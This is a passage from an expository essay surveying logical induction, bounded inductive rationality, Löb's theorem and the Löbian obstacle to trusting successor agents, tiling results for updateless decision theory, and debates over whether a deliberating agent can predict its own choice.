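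Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing each new claim at 0.5. If about one claim in ten is true, a trader that sells one share of each collects 50 cents per claim and pays out 10 cents on average. By adjusting the size of its bets, the trader can limit its possible losses while its gains grow without bound. If the price stayed at 0.02, the trader could profit by buying instead. The theorem is that the price of claim n on day n approaches 0.1, provided the digits are unpredictable, meaning that no efficient method of selecting claims, even one that uses the reasoner's own prices, picks out a group in which the share of true claims differs from one in ten.

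The right probability depends on what efficient programs can find out. If someone discovered a fast test for whether these digits are odd, and they were otherwise unpredictable, the probability that a digit is 7 would approach 0.2 for odd digits, because 7 is one of five odd digits, and 0 for even ones.

Suppose the deductive process eventually proves that the digit in one of these claims is a 7. From that day, a share in that claim is worth $1 under every labelling. If the price stayed near 0.1, a trader could buy one share every day and gain about 90 cents each time with no further risk. The price must therefore approach 1. If the digit is anything else, traders can profit by selling until the price approaches 0.

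Mersenne's question is much easier by this standard. For a prime exponent p, the number of steps in the refined version of Lucas's test grows only as a fixed power of p, so an efficient trader can run it. If claim n concerns the nth prime exponent, the probability a logical inductor assigns to it on day n will be close to 1 or 0, whichever is correct, once n is large enough. But the criterion doesn't fix the probability for the exponent 67 on any particular day, so we can't use it to judge whether Ann's 0.5 was right.

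### What follows from the criterion

The price of every sentence converges. If a sentence's price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.5, a trader could buy one share each time the price was low and sell it when the price was high, gaining at least 10 cents per cycle and never holding more than one share.

The limiting prices are also coherent. Theorems have a limiting price of 1, refutable sentences have a limiting price of 0, and if two sentences are mutually exclusive, the limiting price of "one or the other is true" is the sum of their limiting prices. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. If the price went to 0, a trader starting with $1 could spend 50 cents on a share when the price fell to 0.5, 25 cents on another when it fell to 0.25, and so on, buying infinitely many shares for a total of $1. Some labelling always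 makes the sentence true, so the possible value of those shares would have no upper limit.

A logical inductor violates Gaifman's condition. Gödel showed that some general claims hold for every number although the axioms cannot prove them. The probability the inductor assigns to each instance of such a claim approaches 1, but the probability it assigns to the general claim approaches a value below 1. Mercier and colleagues show that any computable method with coherent limits must violate Gaifman's condition.

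Convergence and coherence in the limit would not be very useful on their own. A program could give every sentence probability 0 until it found a proof, then switch to 1, and every theorem would still end up with the right probability. Garrabrant and colleagues put more emphasis on theorems about timely learning. One of these shows that if an efficient program can generate a sequence of provable sentences, the reasoner's probability for the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are.

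Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and the axioms can prove this for each input but not for all inputs at once. A logical inductor learns to give a high price to "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, even if the program would take much longer than that to run on input n. Otherwise, a trader could profit repeatedly by buying underpriced shares and waiting for the proofs. The inductor also learns to make its prices for "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" add up to about 1 before it knows which is true. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

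Learning how often claims are true is harder if their truth is correlated. Suppose claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block is tied to a distant digit of π, and all its claims are true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. A probability of 0.5 for each claim is sensible if nobody can predict the digits. But after a block of a billion true claims, nearly all the claims to which the reasoner assigned 0.5 have turned out to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues' guarantee of a good match between probabilities and frequencies applies only when the frequency of truth settles toward a fixed value, or when the reasoner can learn whether earlier claims were true before assigning a probability to the next one.

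"Logical Induction" lists 17 features people have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty and shows that its algorithm has 12 of them. The algorithm was designed to have only two: a program can run it, and efficient traders cannot exploit it. The other ten follow from these, including a form of trust in its own future prices. This is good evidence that the requirement to resist exploitation captures something important about reasoning, much as the usefulness of the probability axioms supports the standard betting argument for them.

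### What the guarantees leave out

All the theorems concern what happens eventually. "Approaches 0.1" means that for any margin of error there is a day after which the prices stay within it, but the theorems don't specify which day. Garrabrant and colleagues even prove that a logical inductor remains one if we set all its prices on day 23 to 0, and the same is true of any finite number of days. If a person reasons for only finitely many days, no beliefs they could hold in that time would violate the criterion.

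Mercier and colleagues' objection to probabilities that a program reaches only in the limit therefore still partly holds. They end by asking for a computable probability function that learns logic as it goes. Logical induction comes close to this, and its probabilities can be good long before the proofs are found. But like the guesses that Mercier and colleagues criticize, these probabilities come with no usable bound on their current error.

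The algorithm is also impractical. It searches for prices by brute force, and if the combined trader's orders mention k sentences, checking a single list of prices involves up to 2^k ways of labelling those sentences true or false. And it improves its prices for all sentences without prioritizing the ones that matter for a decision.

A logical inductor can supply probabilities to a separate decision procedure. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, considers programs that can read each other's code and must decide whether to cooperate. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Without a proof, it treats an opponent that almost certainly cooperates the same as one it has no information about. The survey suggests using the probability that a logical inductor assigns to "the opponent cooperates", which can rise gradually while the search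 for a proof continues.

It is less clear how an agent should use such prices to evaluate its own options. To maximize expected utility, it needs to estimate the reward from each option, including those it will not choose. A bet on the reward from an option the agent never takes is never settled, so traders cannot profit from a mistaken estimate. The agent might therefore avoid a good option forever because its estimate is too low. Occasionally choosing at random would provide the missing evidence, but Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, think that rationality should not require agents to randomize.

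### Hypotheses that promise rewards

Oesterheld and colleagues instead define rationality by the rewards that an agent actually receives. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it chooses from a finite list of options, estimates its reward, then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a class of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option in every round and promises a reward for taking it. A boundedly rational inductive agent satisfies two conditions:

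- Its estimates are not too high on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have good evidence for rejecting it. The agent gets this evidence by following the hypothesis in some test rounds and adding up the reward minus the promise. Over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis, this running total must fall below every bound.

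Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the conditions with bets on the binary digits of π. In round t, one option pays the 2^t-th digit, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays a known amount. Suppose the known amount alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, and the agent cannot predict the digits better than chance.

One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises exactly that. The reward always matches the promise, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and its estimates must eventually be at least 0.3 and 0.6 in alternate rounds. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. The digit yields 0.5 on average, so this hypothesis does better in tests than it promises, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.49 in every round. The same holds for any promise below 0.5. In the long run, the agent must therefore estimate at least 0.5 when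 the known amount is 0.3, and at least 0.6 when it is 0.6. Since its estimates can't be too high on average, its actual reward must average at least 0.55. Always taking the known amount would yield an average of only 0.45, and always taking the digit only 0.5, so the agent has to learn to take the digit when the known amount is 0.3 and the known amount when it is 0.6.

To build such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose wealth until they can no longer win. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance every round, so even one with a poor record can eventually afford another test. Hypothesis number i might receive 1/(n·i²) in round n. The total paid out per round then shrinks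 towards 0, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time. If hypothesis 1 promises 0.9 and its advice earns 0.5 on average, each test costs it about 0.4. Its allowance over the first million rounds comes to about 14.4, which pays for roughly 35 tests.

This agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Suppose the same amount were enough, and the agent kept facing real choices and estimating rewards below 1. Then one of its hypotheses could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1. The agent would never take the recommended option, so it would have no evidence for rejecting the hypothesis. This is another diagonal argument, and it shows that the agent must be able to do some calculations that its hypotheses cannot.

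### What this adds for decisions

The theory can guide decisions even where assuming logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this decision, and 0 otherwise. If a deterministic agent knew that it would take the first option, it would also know that the second was worth 1, and would take that instead. But then the second option would give 0. Oesterheld and colleagues show that their agent learns to take the sure 0.5 almost every time. A hypothesis that recommends the first option and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always accurate, while the second option gives nothing whenever the agent takes it. The agent never needs to work out what the second option would have given. More generally, if the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees a certain reward in each round,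 its average reward will be at least that much in the long run.

Two such agents can also play a game against each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Two of these agents can learn to cooperate nearly all the time, even though each cares only about its reward in the current round. For example, if they happened to test defection in the same rounds, each would find that defecting earned less than cooperating. But the theorem allows many other outcomes, because it guarantees only that each player earns at least what it could secure against the worst possible opponent.

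Like logical induction, the theory guarantees good results only in the long run, and its agents do not necessarily have coherent beliefs. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version could require coherence. The agents also ignore how a choice affects later decisions, and they have to keep testing hypotheses that predict too much reward. In the model, a failed test loses the agent at most one round's reward, and another decision always follows. An agent that could make an irreversible mistake would need some way to reject a dangerous hypothesis without trying it.

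## Can a reasoner trust its own reasoning and its successors?

An agent that has to reject a dangerous option without trying it must rely on its own reasoning, so it would help if the agent could first establish that this reasoning is sound. Zoe, in the model with the hen and the dog, always knows that whatever she knows is true. But her knowledge consists of sets of states, and David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed in 1960 that the same assurance can lead to a contradiction for a reasoner whose knowledge consists of sentences.

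### The knower paradox

Let J be the sentence "Ann does not know J". Arithmetic can express such sentences once we code sentences as numbers, much as Kleene's theorem lets a program use its own code. A simple version of Kaplan and Montague's argument makes three assumptions about Ann's knowledge:

- Truth: if Ann knows a sentence, it is true.
- Knowledge of Truth: Ann knows that if she knows J, then J is true.
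- Closure: Ann knows whatever follows by logic and arithmetic from what she knows.

The contradiction takes four steps.

1. Suppose Ann knows J. By Truth, J is true, so she does not know it. This is a contradiction, so Ann does not know J.
2. J is the sentence "Ann does not know J", so J is true.
3. Apart from logic and arithmetic, these steps used only the claim that if Ann knows J, then J is true. Ann knows that claim, so by Closure she knows J.
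4. Ann therefore both knows J and does not know it.

Steps 1 and 2 are harmless on their own. They show that J is a truth Ann cannot know, though Bob can. The trouble starts when Ann can follow the same steps herself, which she can do only if she knows that her knowledge is reliable.

We cannot give up Truth, because nobody can know a falsehood. Real people violate Closure, but an ideal reasoner ought to manage an inference as short as the one to J. That leaves Knowledge of Truth as the natural assumption to drop.

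Many logicians prefer to change the grammar by treating "Ann knows that" as an operator, which attaches to a sentence to form a longer one, as "not" does. J needs a predicate instead, because it refers to a sentence by name. Zoe's K is an operator, and all three principles hold in her model because no event is identical to her not knowing it. *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* describes both the paradox and a similar result about necessity, which Montague published in 1963, as generalizing Tarski's theorem about truth. But Grim, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, argues that switching to operators is not enough to escape the paradox. For example, a language that also has a predicate "is true" can express "Ann knows that J is true", which again refers to J by name.

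Changing the grammar does not help a program that derives sentences from axioms. Derivability by the program is a property of sentences, and arithmetic can express that property whichever grammar we use.

### Löb's theorem

□p stands for the arithmetical sentence "p is provable in Peano arithmetic". In 1955 Martin Löb proved that if Peano arithmetic proves □p → p ("if p is provable, then p"), it also proves p. The same holds for any stronger system whose axioms a program can list.

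The proof relies on three facts about the system. If the system proves a sentence, it can check that proof and so prove that the sentence is provable. It can also prove this first fact about itself, which gives □p → □□p for every p. Finally, it can prove that whatever follows from provable sentences in one step is provable.

Suppose the system proves □p → p, and let L be a sentence equivalent to □L → p ("if L is provable, then p").

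1. The system reasons about what would happen if L were provable. Then □L → p would be provable, because it is equivalent to L. □L would be provable too, by checking the proof of L. So p would be provable. The system has now proved □L → □p.
2. Combining this with □p → p gives □L → p.
3. But □L → p is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L. By checking that proof, it also proves □L.
4. From □L and □L → p, it concludes p.

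Suppose p is Mersenne's false claim that M = 2^67 − 1 is prime. The system cannot consistently prove even the modest-seeming statement that if it can prove M is prime, then M is prime. If it did, it would also prove that M is prime, but it already proves that M is composite.

A consistent system can therefore prove "if p is provable, then p" only for claims p that it proves anyway. It cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, even if that is so. Gödel's theorem that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency is a special case. When p is "0 = 1", the statement "if p is provable, then p" amounts to the claim that the system never proves 0 = 1, which means that it is consistent.

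In terms of the knower paradox, Peano arithmetic satisfies Truth and Closure but not Knowledge of Truth, because it cannot prove its own soundness. This inability is not evidence that its proofs are unreliable. A proof of its own soundness would not be evidence of reliability either, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own soundness.

### Proofs of limited length

Löb's theorem places no limit on the length of proofs, but a real reasoner can write only short ones. Critch (2016) proved a version for bounded reasoners in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Let p(k) be a claim about the number k. Suppose a formal system proves, for all k at once, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. Then, under some assumptions about how much longer a proof becomes when the system checks it, the system proves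 p(k) for every k above some threshold.

Critch applies the theorem to a version of FairBot that searches all proofs of up to k characters and cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other when k is large enough. Let p(k) be the claim that they cooperate. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both copies find it and cooperate, so p(k) is true. The proof system can prove this implication for all k, so the theorem applies. The result is unexpected because each copy seems to be waiting for the other, which suggests that both searches would fail. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument.

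Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, specified a particular proof system and replaced Critch's assumption about proof checking with a theorem that checking a proof of length n takes a proof whose length is at most a polynomial in n of degree 16. They verified their results with the proof checker Lean. They also found a case where a self-fulfilling proof prevents cooperation. One program defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". An earlier paper claimed that this program cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues show that with a large enough limit on proof length it defects against everyone. A proof of the conditional would make the program defect, which would make "I cooperate" false and the conditional trivially true, so by Löb's theorem the proof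 exists.

A system can trust its own proofs to some extent if their length is limited. For any particular claim p and limit m, it can prove "if p has a proof of at most m characters, then p". In principle, it can check every text up to that length. If one of them proves p, the system has p, and if none does, it has shown that there is no such proof. But it cannot establish this for all claims and limits in one general proof.

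Such assurances require longer proofs as the limit rises. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) presents results by Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák on how long a proof a system needs to show that no proof of up to m symbols leads to a contradiction. The required length grows at least as fast as one fixed power of m and no faster than another. If the system could prove its own consistency, it could prove each of these statements by substituting the number m, which would add only about log m symbols. The resulting proof would be shorter than the lower bound allows when m is large, so the lower bound implies Gödel's theorem that the system cannot prove its own consistency.

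Nobody knows how large k must be for Löb's theorem to matter in practice. *Math for AI safety* lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of p must be than the proof of □p → p.

### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out that Löb's theorem creates a problem for an agent that acts only on proofs. For example, a program might control a dam and open the gates only when it has proved that this is safe. To hand control to a faster program with the same axioms and rule, it would first have to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.

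The program can prove that its successor will open the gates only after proving that opening them is safe. It still has to infer "this is safe" from "the successor has proved that this is safe". Since the two programs use the same axioms, that inference requires a proof that whatever these axioms prove to be safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, the program can prove this only if it can already prove that every action is safe, including opening all the gates during a flood. So it has to reject a successor that has the same standards it does. The problem arises even without a successor, because the program has no general proof that it will be safe to act on the proofs it finds tomorrow.

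The program could avoid relying on soundness by working out all of its successor's actions in advance and proving each one safe. But a faster successor is worth building because it will find actions its predecessor could not. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required a theory of trust to allow for a successor whose actions its predecessor cannot predict. They called this requirement the Vingean Principle.

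Another solution is to give the successor weaker axioms. For example, we can start with Peano arithmetic, add an axiom that everything it proves is true, and do the same to each enlarged system until we have added 100 axioms. A program that uses the strongest system can approve a successor that uses the one below it. But each generation can prove less than the last, and the hundredth successor uses only Peano arithmetic, so it cannot approve another in this way.

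How much this matters for AI depends on whether AI systems will rewrite their own way of reasoning. One reader, commenting on *seeking collaborators*, a post about this research, prefers to assume that the top level of a learning algorithm stays fixed while the system it trains becomes very powerful, which would make the problem easier. However, in *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) want guarantees even for systems believed to be unable to modify themselves, in case that belief is wrong.

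### Trust without proof

An agent that acts on probabilities need not demand proof that a new system's reasoning is sound before accepting it, just as developers accept new systems after testing them, without such a proof. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

Self-reference still leads to contradiction if an agent knows its own probabilities exactly. Let G be the sentence "my probability for G is below 0.5". If the agent gives G a probability below 0.5 and knows this, it should be certain that G is true and assign it probability 1. If it gives G a probability of 0.5 or more and knows this, it should be certain that G is false and assign it probability 0.

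Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found in 2013 that approximate self-knowledge avoids the contradiction. Their agent knows its own probabilities to any finite precision. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then

P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

This agent can give G a probability of exactly 0.5. It is certain that the value lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any closer bounds around 0.5, but it gives only a 50% chance that the value is below 0.5. Christiano and his colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that such an assignment exists and is consistent for all sentences at once. As with the noisy version of Ismael's box, a little imprecision restores the fixed point that a sharp threshold removes. But no program can compute their assignment, and an agent that knows its probabilities still needs a reason to trust them.

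Logical inductors, which set prices that no efficient trader can exploit, do trust their future prices in this sense. Suppose that on Monday an inductor assigns a 50% chance to its Friday price for φ being above 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues' self-trust theorem implies that its Monday price for "φ is true and Friday's price is above 0.8" should be at least about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. So if it found out only that its Friday price would be above 0.8, it would give φ a probability of at least about 0.8 too, without needing to know what it will have learned by Friday.

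Otherwise, a trader could profit. If the combined claim cost only 30 cents on Monday, the trader could buy one share of it, sell 0.8 shares of "Friday's price is above 0.8" at 50 cents each, and have 10 cents left over. If Friday's price was 0.8 or less, both kinds of share would be worthless and the trader would keep the 10 cents. If the price was higher, the trader would owe 80 cents but could sell a share of φ for more than that.

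The theorem needs a blurred threshold, so that a price barely above 0.8 hardly counts as being above it. The reason is again a self-referential sentence, "Friday's price for this sentence is below 0.8". This sentence is false whenever its price is above 0.8, so a reasoner that knew this could not trust the high price.

An inductor based on Peano arithmetic also comes to trust that its axioms yield no contradiction within any computable proof length. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. If the axioms are consistent, the inductor's probability on day n that they yield no contradiction by a proof of f(n) or fewer characters approaches 1. Its probability that they *never* yield a contradiction approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms neither prove nor disprove this.

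These results all hold only eventually. They also concern only beliefs, so an agent could trust its later beliefs and still want to change how it will act on them.

### Updateless decision theory

Demski and colleagues define trust this way: one decision-maker trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. An agent tiles if it trusts its future self in this sense. Demski and colleagues hope to extend the idea to people who must decide whether to rely on an AI system, and to AI systems that should let people change or shut them down. Tiling alone does not make an agent safe, because an agent with a harmful goal may also see no reason to change.

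Many ordinary decision theories fail this test. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that sees heads and updates on this will refuse, because paying now only loses $10. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, while a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. The agent would therefore like to rewrite itself in advance so that it pays.

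Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, or UDT, in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the action that it would have wanted to commit to before it made any observations, so it pays the $10 without having to rewrite itself. In Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, the agent considers one observation at a time. It calculates the expected utility of responding to that observation with a given action, using the probabilities it started with.

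UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice, though it knows which turn it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green only $2. It may therefore press red both times. In 2010 Dai fixed this with UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy (a response to every possible observation) at once.

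### Tiling theorems

Demski and colleagues begin with a short proof that UDT 1.1 tiles. A policy may include actions that rewrite the agent's responses to other observations. For any policy π, let eff(π) be the policy that produces the same outward behaviour without any rewriting. If π has a robot resolder its own circuits so that it will turn left tomorrow, then in eff(π) the robot only pretends to solder, and turns left tomorrow anyway. The proof's only assumption, Policy Fairness, is that policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility.

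For any self-modifying policy π, eff(π) contains no rewriting, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). Therefore π and eff(π) have the same outward behaviour and, by Policy Fairness, the same expected utility. The agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because a policy without self-modification is always just as good.

The agent may still be indifferent, in which case the theorem does not rule out the change. Policy Fairness also fails if someone inspects the robot's circuits and pays only for real soldering. Demski and colleagues themselves object that the theorem involves hardly any trust. The agent settles all its responses in one enormous calculation, so it never has to rely on a decision it has not yet made. No realistic agent could plan like this, and the theorem violates the Vingean Principle.

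UDT 1.0 makes its decisions separately, but it needs a further assumption, because an agent stuck on red would choose to rewrite itself to press green. One version of the theorem adds Policy Coordination, which requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as the one it would actually take. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying too, since the agent trusts itself only because they assumed that it thinks well of its own decisions.

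Their most detailed theorem has the agent reason about how it will decide. It uses five assumptions:

- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying action changes the response to just one other observation, and the new response cannot itself be a self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: rewriting a response is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewrite it, given that the agent would respond in the new way anyway.
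- Faith in Joint Argmax: suppose the agent knows only that its later response will be part of the best pair of actions. It expects at least as much utility as if it knew which response that was.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the later response that looks best on its own is also part of the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will choose whatever UDT 1.0 recommends.

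Suppose the robot can solder today to fix tomorrow's response. By Fine-Grained Fairness, soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder and responding that way tomorrow, which is worth no more than the best pair of actions for today and tomorrow. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the robot expects at least as much from taking the best action today and then "whichever response belongs to the best pair" tomorrow. By Action Coordination, that response will look best on its own tomorrow, and by Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the robot will choose it without soldering. So soldering is never strictly better.

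This agent does not need to know what it will do tomorrow, but it does need to know how good its response will be. Demski and colleagues admit that this brings Faith in Joint Argmax close to violating the Vingean Principle, and they compare it to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. The proof also requires the agent to estimate its own estimates, which needs something like Christiano's uncomputable framework. The limits on self-modification are severe, though Demski and colleagues expect some limit to remain for any agent that learns, since it can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change.

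### Where the proofs need omniscience

The detailed theorem requires the agent to know the results of calculations it has not done. Suppose instead that the robot calculates today that the best plan is worth 0.80, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it will miscalculate tomorrow and choose a response that makes the plan worth only 0.30. Leaving the decision until tomorrow is then worth 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.75. The robot gains 0.05 by fixing its response today, so it prefers to modify itself. The assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax excludes this case. Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure also require the agent to be certain of the outcome of its own calculations, and Fine-Grained Fairness requires two of the agent's estimates to match exactly.

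Demski and colleagues would like to use a logical inductor instead, but UDT acts on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. They think a better version of UDT would act as if it had updated whenever that is an advantage. Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging is biased and the agent sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, UDT 1.1 pays when the estimated chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, UDT 1.1 ignores the ones it saw and pays. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, but they have not settled what counts as an observation when a reasoner learns by calculating.

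A 2026 note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows errors that shrink as the agent learns, instead of requiring certainty. It shows that if the agent's expectation falls short of what Faith in Joint Argmax requires by at most ε, the agent sees an advantage of at most ε in modifying itself, as the robot does with ε = 0.05. The note then assumes that the agent faces the same kind of decision infinitely many times and learns as Oesterheld and colleagues' agents do, by testing hypotheses that predict rewards. Under these assumptions, the average shortfall approaches 0, and so does the average advantage that the agent sees in modifying itself.

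This agent's estimates have to track the rewards from the available pairs of actions, and its probabilities have to become accurate about which pairs are better, but it doesn't have to know every theorem. The note still assumes Limited Self-Modification and Fine-Grained Fairness. Its main theorem also assumes that what the agent does in one situation is no evidence about what it does in the other, and that one action is best in the first situation whatever the agent does in the second. The example with the red and green buttons violates this last condition, because which button is better in one situation depends on which button the agent presses in the other.

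The note describes two ways to relax these conditions. The agent can restrict itself to arrangements where the action it takes is the best one whatever it does elsewhere, though this may exclude the best arrangement overall. Or it can commit to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, but more and more rarely. With enough exploration, it will find that pressing green twice pays $10. It can learn the value of a rewrite without rewriting itself, by pretending to do so and then responding in the new way. But exploration works only if the average reward for each pair stays the same over time, and an agent that faces a decision only once cannot use it.

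Even then, the guarantee covers only an average, which can approach 0 while the agent still strongly prefers to modify itself in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. One of those modifications might matter a great deal. The agent also chooses both actions in each round from a single table of estimates. This brings back part of what Demski and colleagues disliked about their theorem for UDT 1.1, where one calculation settles every decision and none has to rely on another.

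The proof depends on the agent and its modified version sharing prices. A successor with its own logical inductor would have different prices, and the note leaves open how the original agent should evaluate it. The program at the dam has a successor of this kind, because a new system would calculate its own estimates.

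## Can an agent predict its own choice while it is deciding?

The robot that considers soldering its own circuits has to predict what it will choose tomorrow. Predicting the choice it is making now may be harder. Suppose an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, but not both, and is still deciding. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that it should not assign a probability to "I will take the $10", a view Levi summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

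### Two betting arguments

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argues that a probability the agent assigned to its own choice while deciding would play no role in the decision. The agent works out what each act is likely to bring about and chooses the act it likes best, however probable that choice was. An agent can still forecast its later acts. Spohn might say that he is unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter, meaning that he is unlikely to face a situation where shorts would be best. That remark is out of place once he has to decide what to put on.

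He also argues from bets, a common way to measure credences. If someone considers $2 a fair price for a ticket that pays $3, their credence is 2/3. Suppose the agent is offered tickets that pay only if it takes the $5. A $12 ticket that pays $18 is worth buying, because the $5 plus a $6 profit comes to $11, which is more than $10. A $4 ticket that pays $6 is not worth buying, because the $5 plus a $2 profit comes to only $7. Both tickets cost two-thirds of what they pay, so no credence can explain why the agent buys one and refuses the other.

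Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses a ticket that pays $1 if the agent takes the $10. At any price below $1, the agent gains by buying the ticket and then taking the $10. Its betting rate is therefore 1, and if betting rates are credences, it is certain that it will take the $10. But Levi thinks that an agent can choose only among acts that it has not ruled out. An agent that is certain that it will take the $10 has only one option left, so a theory of rational choice has nothing to exclude, and the same would happen in every decision. Levi does not call this contradictory, but he would rather give up the agent's probabilities for its own choices than accept this result.

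### Replies to Spohn and Levi

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, objects that Levi's agent can want to buy the ticket and take the $10 without wanting each part on its own. A motorist stuck behind a slow truck may want to change lanes and accelerate, but he will not want to accelerate if he might fail to change lanes. In the same way, an agent with any doubt about taking the $10 would not pay the full $1 for the ticket alone. Levi answers that a deliberating agent controls both parts, so it cannot have that doubt.

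Rabinowicz accepts that bets cannot measure the agent's credence in this situation, because offering a bet changes the agent's reasons for acting. He concludes that the measuring method fails but the credence may still exist. An example in Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* supports him. Hájek is almost certain that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less certain if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so. Nobody would infer that he has no credence about falling asleep. This is a good answer to both betting arguments.

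Levi's worry about an empty theory does not depend entirely on bets, because an agent that knew it would choose the best option, and knew which option that was, would also know its choice. Hájek points out that a rational agent may lack either piece of knowledge. It may somewhat doubt its own rationality, or it may be sure that it will choose the best option but still need to find out which one that is, which is a large part of what deliberation is for. An ideally rational agent might see the best option immediately, but then it would not need to deliberate.

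Banning these probabilities also has awkward consequences, because other probabilities can determine them. Suppose you are choosing between holidays in Iraq and Italy. You think there is a 90% chance that your wife will worry if you go to Iraq, a 10% chance if you go to Italy, and a 30% chance overall. Then your probability of going to Iraq must be (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25. Spohn accepts that the ban extends to every event that depends on the agent's act, so you couldn't assign a probability to your wife's worrying either. Hájek adds that when you started deliberating, you would have to drop any probability you gave last week to going to Iraq, even though you had learned nothing that undermined it.

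An agent's probabilities for its own choices may also be useful. Rabinowicz suggests that the agent can save effort by not thinking hard about options it is very unlikely to choose. The probabilities also help explain why some decisions are unstable. In a well-known example, a man believes that Death is waiting for him in whichever city he will visit, Damascus or Aleppo. The more he leans toward Aleppo, the more he expects Death to be there, so Damascus looks better. Once he leans toward Damascus, Aleppo looks better for the same reason.

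The decision theorist James Joyce goes further and makes these beliefs central to deliberation. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), he argues that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions. In his model, the agent becomes more confident in "I decide to take the $10" as it sees that the $10 is better, and its confidence reaches 1 when it has decided. The belief helps to make itself true, so it is not wishful thinking. Joyce agrees with Levi's side that "I will probably do this, so I should" is a bad argument.

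Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think that much of this dispute is about words. Joyce speaks of a partial belief about one's decision where others would speak of a partly formed intention. Both sides agree that an agent may set aside ordinary evidence about what it will choose, such as a record of its past choices. That seems a reasonable account of people, but it helps less with a program that proves theorems about its own code, because the program has to do something with those theorems whatever we call them.

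### Could an all-knowing agent deliberate?

In *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, Baker argues that no agent can be both omniscient and perfectly rational. The final version of his argument has three premises.

1. An agent that is certain it will do something, on grounds other than its own deliberation, cannot rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
2. A perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about some possible act.
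3. An omniscient agent is certain, on such grounds, of everything it will or will not do.

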